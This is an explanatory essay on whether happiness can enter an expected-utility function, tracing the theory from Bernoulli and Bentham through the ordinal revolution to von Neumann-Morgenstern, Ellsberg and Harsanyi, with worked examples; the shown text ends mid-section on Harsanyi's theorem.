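# Can happiness be put into a utility function? Expected utility, subjective goods and the goals of AI agents

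## What expected utility theory says, and why wealth suits it

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when results are uncertain. A person who follows it gives every possible result a number (its utility), multiplies each number by the probability of that result, adds the products for each option, and takes the option with the largest total. Economists apply it to insurance, investment and other decisions about money, and philosophers debate it as a general standard of rational choice. People often depart from it. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, report that people choosing between gambles in experiments have violated most of its axioms, which are its assumptions about preference. These findings do not settle whether people ought to choose this way.

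The theory works most easily with money, but people mostly want money for the sake of other things, including happiness, calm and satisfaction with their lives. These are subjective goods, meaning states of a person's own mind that the person values. Someone who changes career or has a child is gambling on how life will feel. Applying the theory to such gambles is immediately difficult, and the source of the difficulty is not obvious. The axioms might rule out subjective goods. The axioms might be fine, but happiness might be impossible to measure. Or people might describe the outcomes of their choices badly, as when someone writes down "wins the prize" and leaves out the anxious month of waiting. If the axioms are at fault, a different theory is needed, but if the descriptions are at fault, it may be enough to set up the problem more carefully.

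### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is what a choice may lead to, described in all the detail the chooser cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The three possible outcomes are that the walker ends up dry and unencumbered, dry but encumbered, or wet. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" describes an outcome better than "I have a bathing suit", because a bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts.

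In expected utility theory, a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving an umbrella at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry without having to carry one. A sure thing is also a lottery, with one outcome that has a probability of one.

Preference is a comparative attitude. To prefer one option to another, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is to take it to be more desirable or more choiceworthy. A utility function U gives each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a lottery L that yields outcomes o₁, o₂, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

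EU(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ).

Suppose the walker's utilities are 10 for dry and unencumbered, 5 for dry but encumbered, and 0 for wet. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call this kind of utility decision utility. It represents the weight of each outcome in the walker's choices, which is not necessarily the amount of pleasure the outcome brings.

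### The axioms and the theorem

Why should anyone multiply and add in this way, and not, say, look only at the worst that could happen? The standard answer comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book of 1944 by a mathematician and an economist. They began with conditions on a person's preferences and derived the formula from them. In the modern arrangement that Schmeidler and Wakker give, the conditions are these:

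- Completeness and transitivity: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them; and if the person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the person ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then A mixed with a small enough chance of C is still better than B, and C mixed with a small enough chance of A is still worse than B. No outcome is so good or so terrible that a tiny chance of it swamps everything else.
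- Independence: take any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p greater than zero. The person prefers A to B if and only if the person prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C".

Completeness is a strong demand, and von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that a person may be unable to say which of two alternatives is better. Someone might, for example, have no settled view on whether an ascetic monk's life is better than a happy libertine's.

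Expected utility theory depends most on the independence axiom. Suppose a traveller prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo. A friend offers to toss a coin. On heads the traveller gets a trip, whose destination must be named beforehand, and on tails the traveller stays at home. Independence implies that the traveller should name Rome. The chance of staying at home is the same either way, and the traveller will never have both the trip and the week at home, so neither can make the other better or worse. Goods that a person owns together can affect each other's value, as a left shoe is worth more with a matching right shoe. The argument assumes that what might have happened does not affect the value of what does happen, and a person prone to regret or disappointment may doubt that.

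The 1944 book never explicitly states the axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first versions in the same 1950 issue of the journal *Econometrica*. Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 why the original theory had not needed to state it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied their mixing operation to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. They had therefore assumed independence without saying so. Critics of expected utility have often criticized this assumption since.

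The theorem is that a person whose preferences satisfy these axioms has a utility function such that the person prefers whichever of any two lotteries has the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms.

An example of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with some numbers added, shows how the construction works. A person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Tea is assigned a utility of 1 and milk a utility of 0. The person then chooses between a sure cup of coffee and a glass that contains tea with probability p and milk otherwise. If p is close to 1, the person takes the glass, and if p is close to 0, the coffee. At some value of p in between, the two are equally good, and if that value is 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7. By independence, replacing coffee in any lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance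 of milk makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Every lottery over the three drinks is therefore equivalent to some overall chance of tea against milk, and the better lottery is the one with the greater chance of tea. For instance, a 50-50 lottery between tea and coffee is equivalent to a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of tea, and this chance is the lottery's expected utility.

### Ordinal and interval scales

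The choice of 1 for tea and 0 for milk was arbitrary, and how much such numbers mean depends on the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, talc scores 1 and topaz 8 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, but ratios of differences stay the same whatever zero and unit are chosen. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 40 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 20, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 104 and 68.

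Expected utility needs an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this by changing the walker's utilities from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2, which keeps the three outcomes in the same order. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4, while leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice depends on the spacing between the utilities, which an ordinal scale doesn't represent.

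Changing the zero or unit of a utility function, by contrast, does not change how it ranks lotteries. If V = aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, then the expected value of V is a × EU + b, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to one. The theorem shows that these are the only changes that preserve every ranking, so a person's utility function is unique up to its zero and unit. Since each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, the theory provides no way to add one person's utilities to another's.

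### A gamble over wealth and a gamble over happiness

Schmeidler and Wakker describe a market vendor who can order 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each and sell them at $2. The vendor gains $50 if the weather is good and all the portions sell, and loses $50 if the weather is bad and none do. Suppose also that the vendor has $100 in total, good weather has a probability of one half, and the vendor's utility is the natural logarithm of total wealth. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this form of utility in 1738, arguing that an extra coin matters less to the rich than to the poor.

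Ordering the ice cream is then a 50-50 chance of ending up with $50 or $150. The average is $100. The expected utility is 0.5 × ln 50 + 0.5 × ln 150, or about 4.461, which is the logarithm of 86.60, so the gamble is worth as much to the vendor as a sure $86.60. A sure $90 is better than the gamble, and so is the $100 that the vendor keeps by not ordering. Ordering becomes worthwhile only if the probability of good weather rises above about 63%. These conclusions don't change if the vendor counts in cents, which adds the same constant (ln 100) to every utility, or uses logarithms to base 10, which only changes the unit of utility.

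Moving to a new city offers a 50-50 chance of "happiness 5" or "happiness 9", and staying put offers a sure "happiness 7". The same calculation gives a tie on these numbers, since the average of 5 and 9 is 7. But if the numbers record only an order, their square roots would serve equally well, and on that scale staying wins by 2.65 to 2.62. Their squares would also serve, and then moving wins by 53 to 49. The calculation can't settle the choice until someone specifies what the differences between the numbers mean.

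Even if the numbers form an interval scale, we still have to convert happiness into utility, because a person might be as cautious about risking happiness as the vendor is about risking money. The logarithm is unsuitable for this because its results depend on where the scale's zero is, and the zero of an interval scale is arbitrary. With the original scores, the logarithm makes the move worth a sure happiness of 6.71. If we add 10 to every score, repeat the calculation and subtract the 10, the move is worth 6.88. A sure happiness of 6.8 is therefore better than moving under the first scoring and worse under the second. Wealth doesn't have this problem because its zero is fixed at having no money.

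Besides lacking a scale, "happiness 9" does not specify whether it means a moment, a year or a whole life. It is also unclear who could check that the person had reached it. A bank can offer a 50% chance of $150 by tossing a coin, but there is no obvious way to offer a 50% chance of happiness 9, because nobody can hand over happiness. How happy the new city makes the person may also depend on how high their hopes for it were.

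### What makes wealth convenient

Wealth has the advantage of being publicly observable. Two people who look in the vendor's cash box will agree on what is in it, and they can compare it with what the vendor predicted. Wealth also has a unit, and amounts of it can be added together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied heavily on these properties. For most of their book they assumed that everyone in the economy pursues money, which they took to be divisible, transferable and identical in quantity to whatever satisfaction people want. They called their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic" because they had another problem to solve and wanted this one out of the way. They also remarked that measuring utility is pointless for an entrepreneur who can calculate in costs and profits.

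Wealth can also be paired with any probability and any state of the world, which is a way things may turn out that the chooser does not control. One can promise $150 if it rains, if it stays dry, or whatever happens. This matters most in the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, where the theorist is not given probabilities in advance but works them out from a person's preferences among acts. Savage needed constant acts, which are imagined acts that give the same outcome in every state. A constant act that pays $150 is easy to picture. It is harder to picture one that gives total bliss to everyone, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it would have to do so even in the state where a meteor wipes out the human race.

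Finally, once a person has acted, the amount of money they receive does not depend on what they believe or want. A bet pays the same to a winner who longed for the money and to one who hardly cared. The general reason, according to Kusser and Spohn (1992) in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, is that desires greatly influence the external world, but only through the acts they lead to. A person can therefore work out how likely each external result is, given each act, without first knowing how strongly they will end up desiring the act. This may not be possible with feelings.

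Wealth is not perfect in these respects, because the value of the same amount can vary with the state of the world. Schmeidler and Wakker give the example of family income, which may be more or less desirable depending on whether the head of the family is alive.

The axioms require none of these advantages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated them for abstract "entities", and the theorem holds for any set of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a banana, a million dollars, a new car and death as possible prizes. According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*, a guide to the theorem, much of the derivation can proceed without mentioning lotteries or outcomes. Outcomes can therefore include feelings, and the axioms do not restrict expected utility theory to measurable things.

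It may still be true of the theory in use, and the conveniences differ in importance. The lack of a unit does not seem fatal, since tea, coffee and milk have no common unit either, and the person's choices among lotteries supplied one. Public observation matters to anyone who has to act on another person's behalf, such as an adviser or an economist, but much less to a person choosing alone. The free pairing of outcomes with probabilities is closer to the axioms, because completeness requires preferences among all lotteries, including those that nobody could ever run. Schmeidler and Wakker call the assumption that all lotteries are available "sometimes" heroic, though for Savage's version they add that a chooser need only be convinced that the full ranking is possible in principle. The importance of keeping outcomes independent of beliefs and desires is the hardest to assess. No axiom mentions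 this independence, but the vendor's sum relied on it from the first line, where the gain of $50 was settled before the vendor's desire for it came in.

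## Pleasure as a quantity, and why economists gave it up (1738 to 1938)

### Bernoulli and the value of a ducat

The logarithm used to value the vendor's gamble comes from Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who thought his colleagues valued gambles wrongly. They multiplied each possible gain by its probability and added the results, so a gamble had the same value for everybody. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, Bernoulli considers a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of twenty thousand ducats or nothing. By the usual rule, the ticket is worth ten thousand. Bernoulli thought that the poor man would do well to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both can be right only if the worth of a ducat depends on who receives it. He therefore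 replaced the sums of money in the calculation with the advantage the money brings its owner, which he called *emolumentum* and his English translator called "utility".

To calculate anything, Bernoulli had to say how advantage grows with wealth. He assumed that a very small gain brings utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth the person already has. An extra ducat then matters ten times as much to someone with 100 ducats as to someone with 1,000. If wealth x rises by a tiny amount dx, utility y rises by

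dy = b dx / x,

where b is a constant. Adding up these tiny gains, from a starting wealth of a to a final wealth of x, gives

y = b log(x / a).

On this curve, going from 100 ducats to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Bernoulli's own example uses the same numbers as the ice-cream vendor's gamble. Two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on an even game. The bet lowers the value of each player's position by more than 13 ducats, and Bernoulli took this as nature's warning to avoid dice.

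His argument for the assumption is rather weak. He compares a man who has a hundred thousand ducats with a man who has the same number of half-ducats, and says that a ducat means to the first exactly what a half-ducat means to the second, which already assumes that only proportions matter. He also recognizes exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs two thousand more ducats to buy his freedom and values them more than a poorer man would. He sets aside differences in temperament because he means to compare a person only with himself at different levels of wealth.

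The problem that prompted the paper came from his cousin Nicolas Bernoulli, and it now bears the name of St Petersburg, where the paper appeared. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the game ends on a given throw halves as the prize doubles, so every throw adds half a ducat to Paul's average winnings:

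½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum has no limit, so by the old rule Paul should refuse any finite price for his place in the game. Yet Nicolas said that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell it for twenty ducats.

With the logarithm, the value of the game to a player who has a ducats is

(a + 1)^(1/2) × (a + 2)^(1/4) × (a + 4)^(1/8) × … − a.

For a player with no other wealth, this is 1^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 4^(1/8) × 8^(1/16) and so on. Since every prize is a power of 2, the product is 2 raised to the power 0 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …, which equals 1, so the game is worth exactly 2 ducats to this player. It is worth about 3 to a player with ten ducats, 4 to one with a hundred and 6 to one with a thousand.

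Bernoulli then prints a 1728 letter in which Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, solves the same problem in two other ways. If money beyond about 17 million ducats adds no pleasure, the game is worth 13 ducats. If pleasure grows as the square root of the money, the game is worth about 2.9 ducats. All these answers are finite and none is absurd, but nothing in the game shows which curve describes the pleasure of having money. Bernoulli could leave this open because the outcomes of his gambles were amounts of money rather than happiness, and only the curve was subjective.

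### Bentham's sum of pleasures

The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham wanted to measure pleasure rather than money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, he held that pleasure is the only good and that the desire for pleasure and the fear of pain lie behind every human motive. A legislator therefore needs to know how much pleasure or pain a law will cause. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham lists seven things that determine the amount. The first four are the pleasure's intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. The next two apply to the act that produces the pleasure, and are fecundity (the chance that more pleasures will follow) and purity (the chance that pains will not). The last is extent, the number of people affected.

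Bentham judges an act by adding up the pleasures it brings each person it affects, subtracting the pains, and totalling the results across people. If we treat the certainty of a pleasure or pain as its probability, this is an expected-value calculation in units of pleasure. It has no counterpart to Bernoulli's curve, so a 50% chance of 10 units of pleasure counts the same as a certain 5 units.

Bentham expected people to keep the procedure in mind, but not to carry out all of it before every decision. He defended it with the example of land. People value an estate for the pleasures it makes possible, and they pay more if they will hold it for longer, get it sooner or be surer of getting it. But he added that buyers never think of the intensity of those pleasures, because it depends on what each owner will do with the land. His example therefore supports measuring duration, nearness and certainty,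 but not intensity, which is the only one of the four that belongs to the feeling itself.

The American economist Wesley Mitchell, in *Bentham's Felicific Calculus* (1918), lists among the assumptions of Bentham's method that money can serve as a common denominator for sensations of different kinds. If a person would pay at most ten shillings for a concert and the same for a dinner, the two pleasures count as equal. This is reasonable for one person at one level of wealth, but it fails between people, because if Bernoulli was even roughly right, ten shillings from a labourer represent much more pleasure than ten from a landowner. Correcting for wealth would require knowing how pleasure grows with money, which takes a measure of pleasure other than money.

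### Jevons, Edgeworth and the missing unit

William Stanley Jevons, a founder of mathematical economics, built his theory on Bentham's pleasures and pains, though he admitted he could hardly conceive of a unit for them. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he proposed to measure feelings by their effects. Just as physicists compare gravity in different places by watching a pendulum, economists could compare feelings by watching decisions. "The will is our pendulum," Jevons wrote, and market price lists record its swings.

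Jevons needed less from this pendulum than Bentham would have. A shopper who stops buying sugar shows that a little more sugar would give roughly as much pleasure as the money it costs. Jevons's theory uses only such points of near equality, so he never had to say how much pleasure the whole bag of sugar gave, or that one pleasure was three times as great as another.

The weak point in Jevons's argument is the link between choosing and enjoying. He quotes the philosopher Alexander Bain, who held that calling one of two pleasures the greater just means that it sways the action. If so, choices do measure pleasure, but only by definition. Jevons partly saw this when he noted that once we call every motive that attracts us a pleasure, we cannot deny that pleasure governs all we do. His pendulum registers decision utility, the weight a thing has in a person's choices, and a person may choose the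 sugar without enjoying it.

Jevons also saw no way to compare feelings between people. If all of one person's feelings were a thousand times stronger than another's, he wrote, nobody would ever find out. Both people would make the same choices, since multiplying all of someone's pleasures by a thousand doesn't change their order or relative sizes. But he thought economics could do without the comparison, because each person weighs their motives only against other motives of their own.

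Francis Ysidro Edgeworth was trying to turn Bentham's ethics into an exact science, and in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he argued that there can be no systematic morality unless we compare the happiness of different people. Jevons had found a unit of pleasure inconceivable, but Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He took the idea from psychophysics, the new experimental study of sensation, in which Gustav Fechner had built scales of sensation from just noticeable differences.

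Edgeworth asks the reader to imagine a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that continuously measures the intensity of a person's pleasure. The reading varies with the passions, sometimes staying near zero for hours and occasionally jumping. A photographic apparatus records the readings on a moving surface, plotting intensity against time. The person's happiness between two moments is the area under the curve between them, and the happiness of a population is the sum of these areas for all its members. Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, reports that Edgeworth thought utility was directly measurable and put his hopes in new developments in "physio-psychology".

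The area means something only if all the noticeable steps are equal. Edgeworth called this a first principle "incapable of proof", but he still argued for it. If one just noticeable step were preferable to another, he argued, it would contain more pleasure and so would really consist of at least two noticeable steps. But this follows only if a bigger difference in pleasure always contains more noticeable steps, which is the point in question. Edgeworth admitted that his argument was not a deduction. He compared the principle to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we see no difference between them. Fechner's own use of such steps was controversial too. Dzhafarov and Colonius write in *Fechnerian Idea* that critics have accused him ever since of conceptual confusion about them and of faulty mathematics.

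Edgeworth extended the principle to comparisons between people, so that a just noticeable step counts the same whoever feels it. Suppose one person can distinguish 20 levels between indifference and the greatest delight, and another can distinguish 40. By Edgeworth's rule, the second person's greatest delight is twice as great as the first's. But the two delights might instead be equal, with the second person merely noticing finer differences. The hedonimeter could not settle this, because its scale is already marked in noticeable steps.

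Edgeworth compared society to a set of engines that turn fuel into energy with different efficiency, and concluded that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should have more of the means to it. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) describes how Edgeworth tied each individual's capacity for pleasure to a place in the evolutionary order.

Edgeworth's best point, made in reply to Jevons, was that adding up your own pleasures already involves the same sort of difficulty as adding up other people's, because yesterday's joy is no longer there to compare with today's. He added that estimates of other people's pleasures may be rougher, but there are more people to observe, and many rough observations can be as good as a few precise ones. His reply shows that comparing pleasures between people is not uniquely hard, but it doesn't make comparisons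 within one life any more certain.

### Rankings instead of amounts

The American economist Irving Fisher thought that economists should not concern themselves with any of this. In his thesis, published as a book in 1892, he called the "foisting of Psychology upon Economics" "inappropriate and vicious". According to *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility* (Dimand, 2023), Edgeworth still reviewed the thesis enthusiastically and, as editor of the *Economic Journal*, published Fisher's first four articles.

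Fisher argued that the theory of demand needs only a person's rankings of baskets of goods. For example, a shopper might have 2 loaves of bread and 6 packets of tea, and get utility equal to the two numbers multiplied together, which is 12. A tiny extra amount of bread would then add utility at a rate of 6 per loaf, and a tiny extra amount of tea at a rate of 2 per packet. At the margin, a loaf is worth three times as much to the shopper as a packet, so the shopper will be content with this basket if a loaf costs three times as much as a packet. If all the utilities are squared, the basket scores 144 and the two rates become 144 and 48, but their ratio is still three. Any other set of numbers that keeps the baskets in the same order gives the same ratio, and therefore the same purchases at every price.

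Economists draw this as an indifference curve, a line through all the baskets that the shopper finds equally good. Its slope at any point is the ratio. Dimand points out that Edgeworth had drawn such curves in 1881, in the same book as the hedonimeter. Finding the curve requires knowing only which of two baskets the shopper prefers.

Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto made preference the basic notion. Utility became an index, a convenient way of writing down a ranking in numbers, as Moscati's chapter *Ordinal Utility* puts it. Bernoulli, like most later economists, thought that each extra unit of a good brings less utility than the last. This law lost its meaning once utility was only an index. If the shopper's tea stays fixed and utility is the square root of loaves times packets, each extra loaf brings less utility than the last. If utility is the square of loaves times packets,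 each extra loaf brings more. Both formulas give the same ranking, so the shopper's preferences cannot determine whether the law holds.

John Hicks and Roy Allen, in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), rebuilt the theory of demand without measurable utility. Instead of diminishing utility, they assumed that the more bread a person has relative to tea, the less tea the person will give up for another loaf. They could then separate the two effects of a price change, neither of which involves an amount of pleasure. When bread becomes cheaper, people switch to it from other goods, and they can also afford more of everything.

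Paul Samuelson went further in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), which begins with purchases and does not assume even a ranking. He required only that choices be consistent. Suppose bread and tea each cost £1, and a shopper with £4 buys 3 loaves and 1 packet, although 1 loaf and 3 packets would have cost the same. The next week tea costs £2, and the same shopper spends £7 on 1 loaf and 3 packets, although the earlier basket would have cost £5. The shopper has now chosen each basket over the other when they could afford both. Samuelson ruled such reversals out, and economists later called the approach revealed preference. Whether shoppers meet his condition does not show how happy they are.

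Not all economists gave up measurable utility willingly. Dimand judges that the change strengthened the theory of demand but weakened the basis for using economics to judge policy. Fisher himself wanted taxes to impose an equal sacrifice on everyone, and nobody can work out equal sacrifices from rankings. He and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch therefore spent part of the 1920s and 1930s trying to measure how quickly the utility of money falls as income rises. They looked for a class of goods whose utility did not depend on what else people consumed, to use as a fixed yardstick, but did not find one.

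### Robbins on rich and poor

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked the argument that Fisher and Frisch had wanted to support. The argument was that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a rich man values a pound less than a poor man does, and so moving pounds from the rich to the poor increases total satisfaction, provided that production does not suffer. Robbins rejected the first inference because the premise concerns one person at different incomes and implies nothing about how much one person values a pound compared with another.

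If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, Robbins argued, they can ask A, or offer A both and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't settle it, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins regarded the everyday assumption that other people are much like ourselves as a convention. If someone from another civilization declared that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one, we might be indignant, but we could not prove him wrong. Edgeworth had made a similar claim when he compared people to engines that produce different amounts of pleasure from the same means.

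Robbins objected only to presenting such judgments as scientific findings. He was himself willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction for convenience. Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining*, argues that Robbins thought applied policy must include value judgments, and that later economists lost this part of his message.

Robbins's easy and hard cases differ in more than the number of people. The easy case is about which of two things one person prefers, and the hard case is about how much satisfaction two people get. Watching A shop also won't tell us how much more A enjoyed life at twenty than at forty, and A's memory may be wrong. Edgeworth made this point in reply to Jevons. Robbins's remark about blood would also rule out thermometers, since by the same reasoning a thermometer tests only mercury. People trust thermometers because different kinds agree with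 one another and with what else is known about heat. Whether measures of satisfaction could ever agree in that way is a question for research, and Robbins did not settle it by definition.

### Which objections still stand

Jevons had already written in a single chapter that nobody can observe pleasure directly or compare it between people, and that economics does not need the comparison. Later economists often combined such points with Fisher's proof about demand into one case against using pleasure in economics, but they are separate objections, and some have held up better than others.

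The objection about comparing people still holds against anyone who relies on choices alone. Jevons's multiplication by a thousand doesn't change anyone's choices, so it can't be detected from them. Comparing people requires other evidence, such as what they report or how their bodies react, and an assumption about how that evidence relates to feeling. Such comparisons matter greatly for taxes and laws. But someone who cares only about their own happiness can decide whether to move to a new city without comparing their happiness with anyone else's.

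It is also true that nobody can observe pleasure, but this once seemed more decisive than it does now. Moscati's *Measuring Utility* traces its earlier force to an older idea of measurement, held by Jevons and his contemporaries and later by Pareto, that to measure a thing is to find how many times it contains a unit. By that standard, a quantity without a unit cannot be measured. In the first half of the twentieth century, physicists, philosophers and psychologists developed a looser standard, which economists took up in the 1950s. Under it, people measure things whenever they assign them numbers whose relations match the relations among the things themselves. Whether pleasure can be measured then depends on which comparisons people can make consistently. *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) sets out a theorem for pleasure similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with clock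 time in place of chance. Such a theorem states the conditions a person's judgments must meet for a scale to exist, and experiments have to show whether anyone's judgments meet them.

The 1892 proof that demand theory can do without amounts of pleasure still holds, but it covers only the explanation of demand. A grocer can predict ice cream sales without knowing how ice cream tastes, even though customers buy it for the taste. The proof also applies to purchases whose results the buyer knows. With gambles, as the walker's umbrella showed, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, and a ranking of sure outcomes gives only the order.

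Pareto himself had asked whether the spacing could be recovered by having people rank changes as well as outcomes, judging, for example, that going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from C to D. Someone who can do this for happiness might judge that the step from "happiness 5" to "happiness 7" equals the step from 7 to 9. That judgment would rule out both the square roots and the squares that left the decision about moving unsettled. Moscati, in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, shows that interval-scale utility grew out of this discussion, although many histories treat it as the doctrine that Pareto's followers overthrew. The debate was most intense between 1934 and 1938, with Samuelson a central participant, and it had not quite ended in 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing from choices between gambles.

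## Utility measured from gambles, and whether it measures happiness (1944 to today)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew of Pareto's idea that people might rank improvements as well as outcomes, but they doubted that anyone could reliably observe whether one step in satisfaction equals another. People can choose between gambles in front of an observer, so they took the spacing from gambles instead. In the tea-and-coffee example, a 30% risk of falling from coffee to milk exactly offsets a 70% chance of rising from coffee to tea, so the fall must matter 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much as the rise. In general, if B is as good as a gamble that gives a worse outcome C with probability p and a better outcome A otherwise, then

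(U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(B)) = (1 − p) / p.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with heat. People could once say only that one body felt warmer than another. Thermometers then put temperature on an interval scale, and thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero. They meant gambles to put utility on an interval scale too, but did not try to find an absolute zero for it.

The comparison holds only in part, because von Neumann and Morgenstern had one kind of instrument and no other to check it against. They also wrote that they had practically defined utility as whatever people may correctly multiply by probabilities and add up. By that definition, the choices of someone who obeys the axioms always measure utility correctly, but the definition doesn't mention happiness.

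It also leaves out any thrill or fear from taking a risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether their axioms had ruled such feelings out, and thought that the rule for two-stage lotteries came closest to doing so. By this rule, a 50% chance of winning a ticket that has a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of the prize, but a person who enjoys suspense may prefer two draws. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered the rule plausible unless economists adopted a much more refined psychology, and said that nobody could describe a "specific utility of gambling" at this level without contradiction.

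Suppose someone dislikes uncertainty so much that every gamble is worth 1 unit less to them than its expected utility, however small the risk. They can have an outcome with a utility of 10 for sure, or take a gamble with a 99% chance of that outcome and a 1% chance of a better one, with a utility of 11. The gamble has an expected utility of 10.01 but is worth only 9.01 to them, so they turn it down even though it cannot end worse than the sure outcome. This is foolish only if the suspense doesn't bother them. Wakker, Diecidue and Schmidt prove in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* that a utility of gambling almost always leads either to choices like this one or to circular preferences.

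### The identification problem

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg thought the word "utility" had become misleading. In *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), he distinguished the satisfaction that economists such as Jevons had written about, for which the evidence is introspection, from the index that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from people's choices between gambles. Because the two are measured differently, he saw no reason to assume they would give the same numbers.

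Suppose a person is indifferent between staying in their home town (B) and moving to a new city with a 50-50 chance of thriving (A) or being lonely (C). If A has a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, B has a utility of 0.5. We might conclude that the person would be half as happy at home as when thriving in the city, with happiness of 10 in A, 5 in B and 0 in C. These numbers fit the choice if the person is neutral towards risks to happiness, so that utility is happiness divided by ten.

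But the person might be cautious. Suppose their happiness would be 0 if lonely, 2.5 at home and 10 if thriving, and utility is the square root of a tenth of happiness. Staying at home then has a utility of √0.25, which is again 0.5. Life at home is much closer in happiness to loneliness than to thriving, but the person won't risk it for less than an even chance of thriving. A person who enjoys risking happiness could make the same choice with a happiness of about 7.1 at home.

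Asking about more gambles doesn't help. Suppose the person finds another outcome, D, just as good as a 50-50 gamble on B or C. D then has a utility of 0.25.

| Outcome | Utility | Happiness if neutral to risk | Happiness if cautious | Happiness if fond of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| D | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three happiness columns predict the same choices in every gamble over these outcomes. We can make another such column from any curve f that rises with happiness by assigning each outcome the level of happiness h for which f(h) equals its utility. The expected value of f(h) is then the expected utility, so no choice changes.

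None of this affects predictions of what the person will do, but it matters to someone who wants to make people happy and can help only one of two people with these preferences. The helper could bring one of them home from a lonely life in the city (C to B), or help the other, who already lives at home, to thrive there (B to A). If both people are neutral to risk, either kind of help adds 5 units of happiness. If both are cautious, the first adds 2.5 units and the second adds 7.5.

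Direct judgments about the size of improvements, of the kind Pareto imagined, could settle which column is right. Franz Alt showed in 1936 how such judgments could produce a scale if they were consistent enough, but von Neumann and Morgenstern thought them too hard to observe.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless used utilities from gambles to defend Bentham's sum of pleasures. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents a version of his 1955 theorem that makes two assumptions. The first is that judgments about what is good for each person, and about what is good overall, all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The second is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

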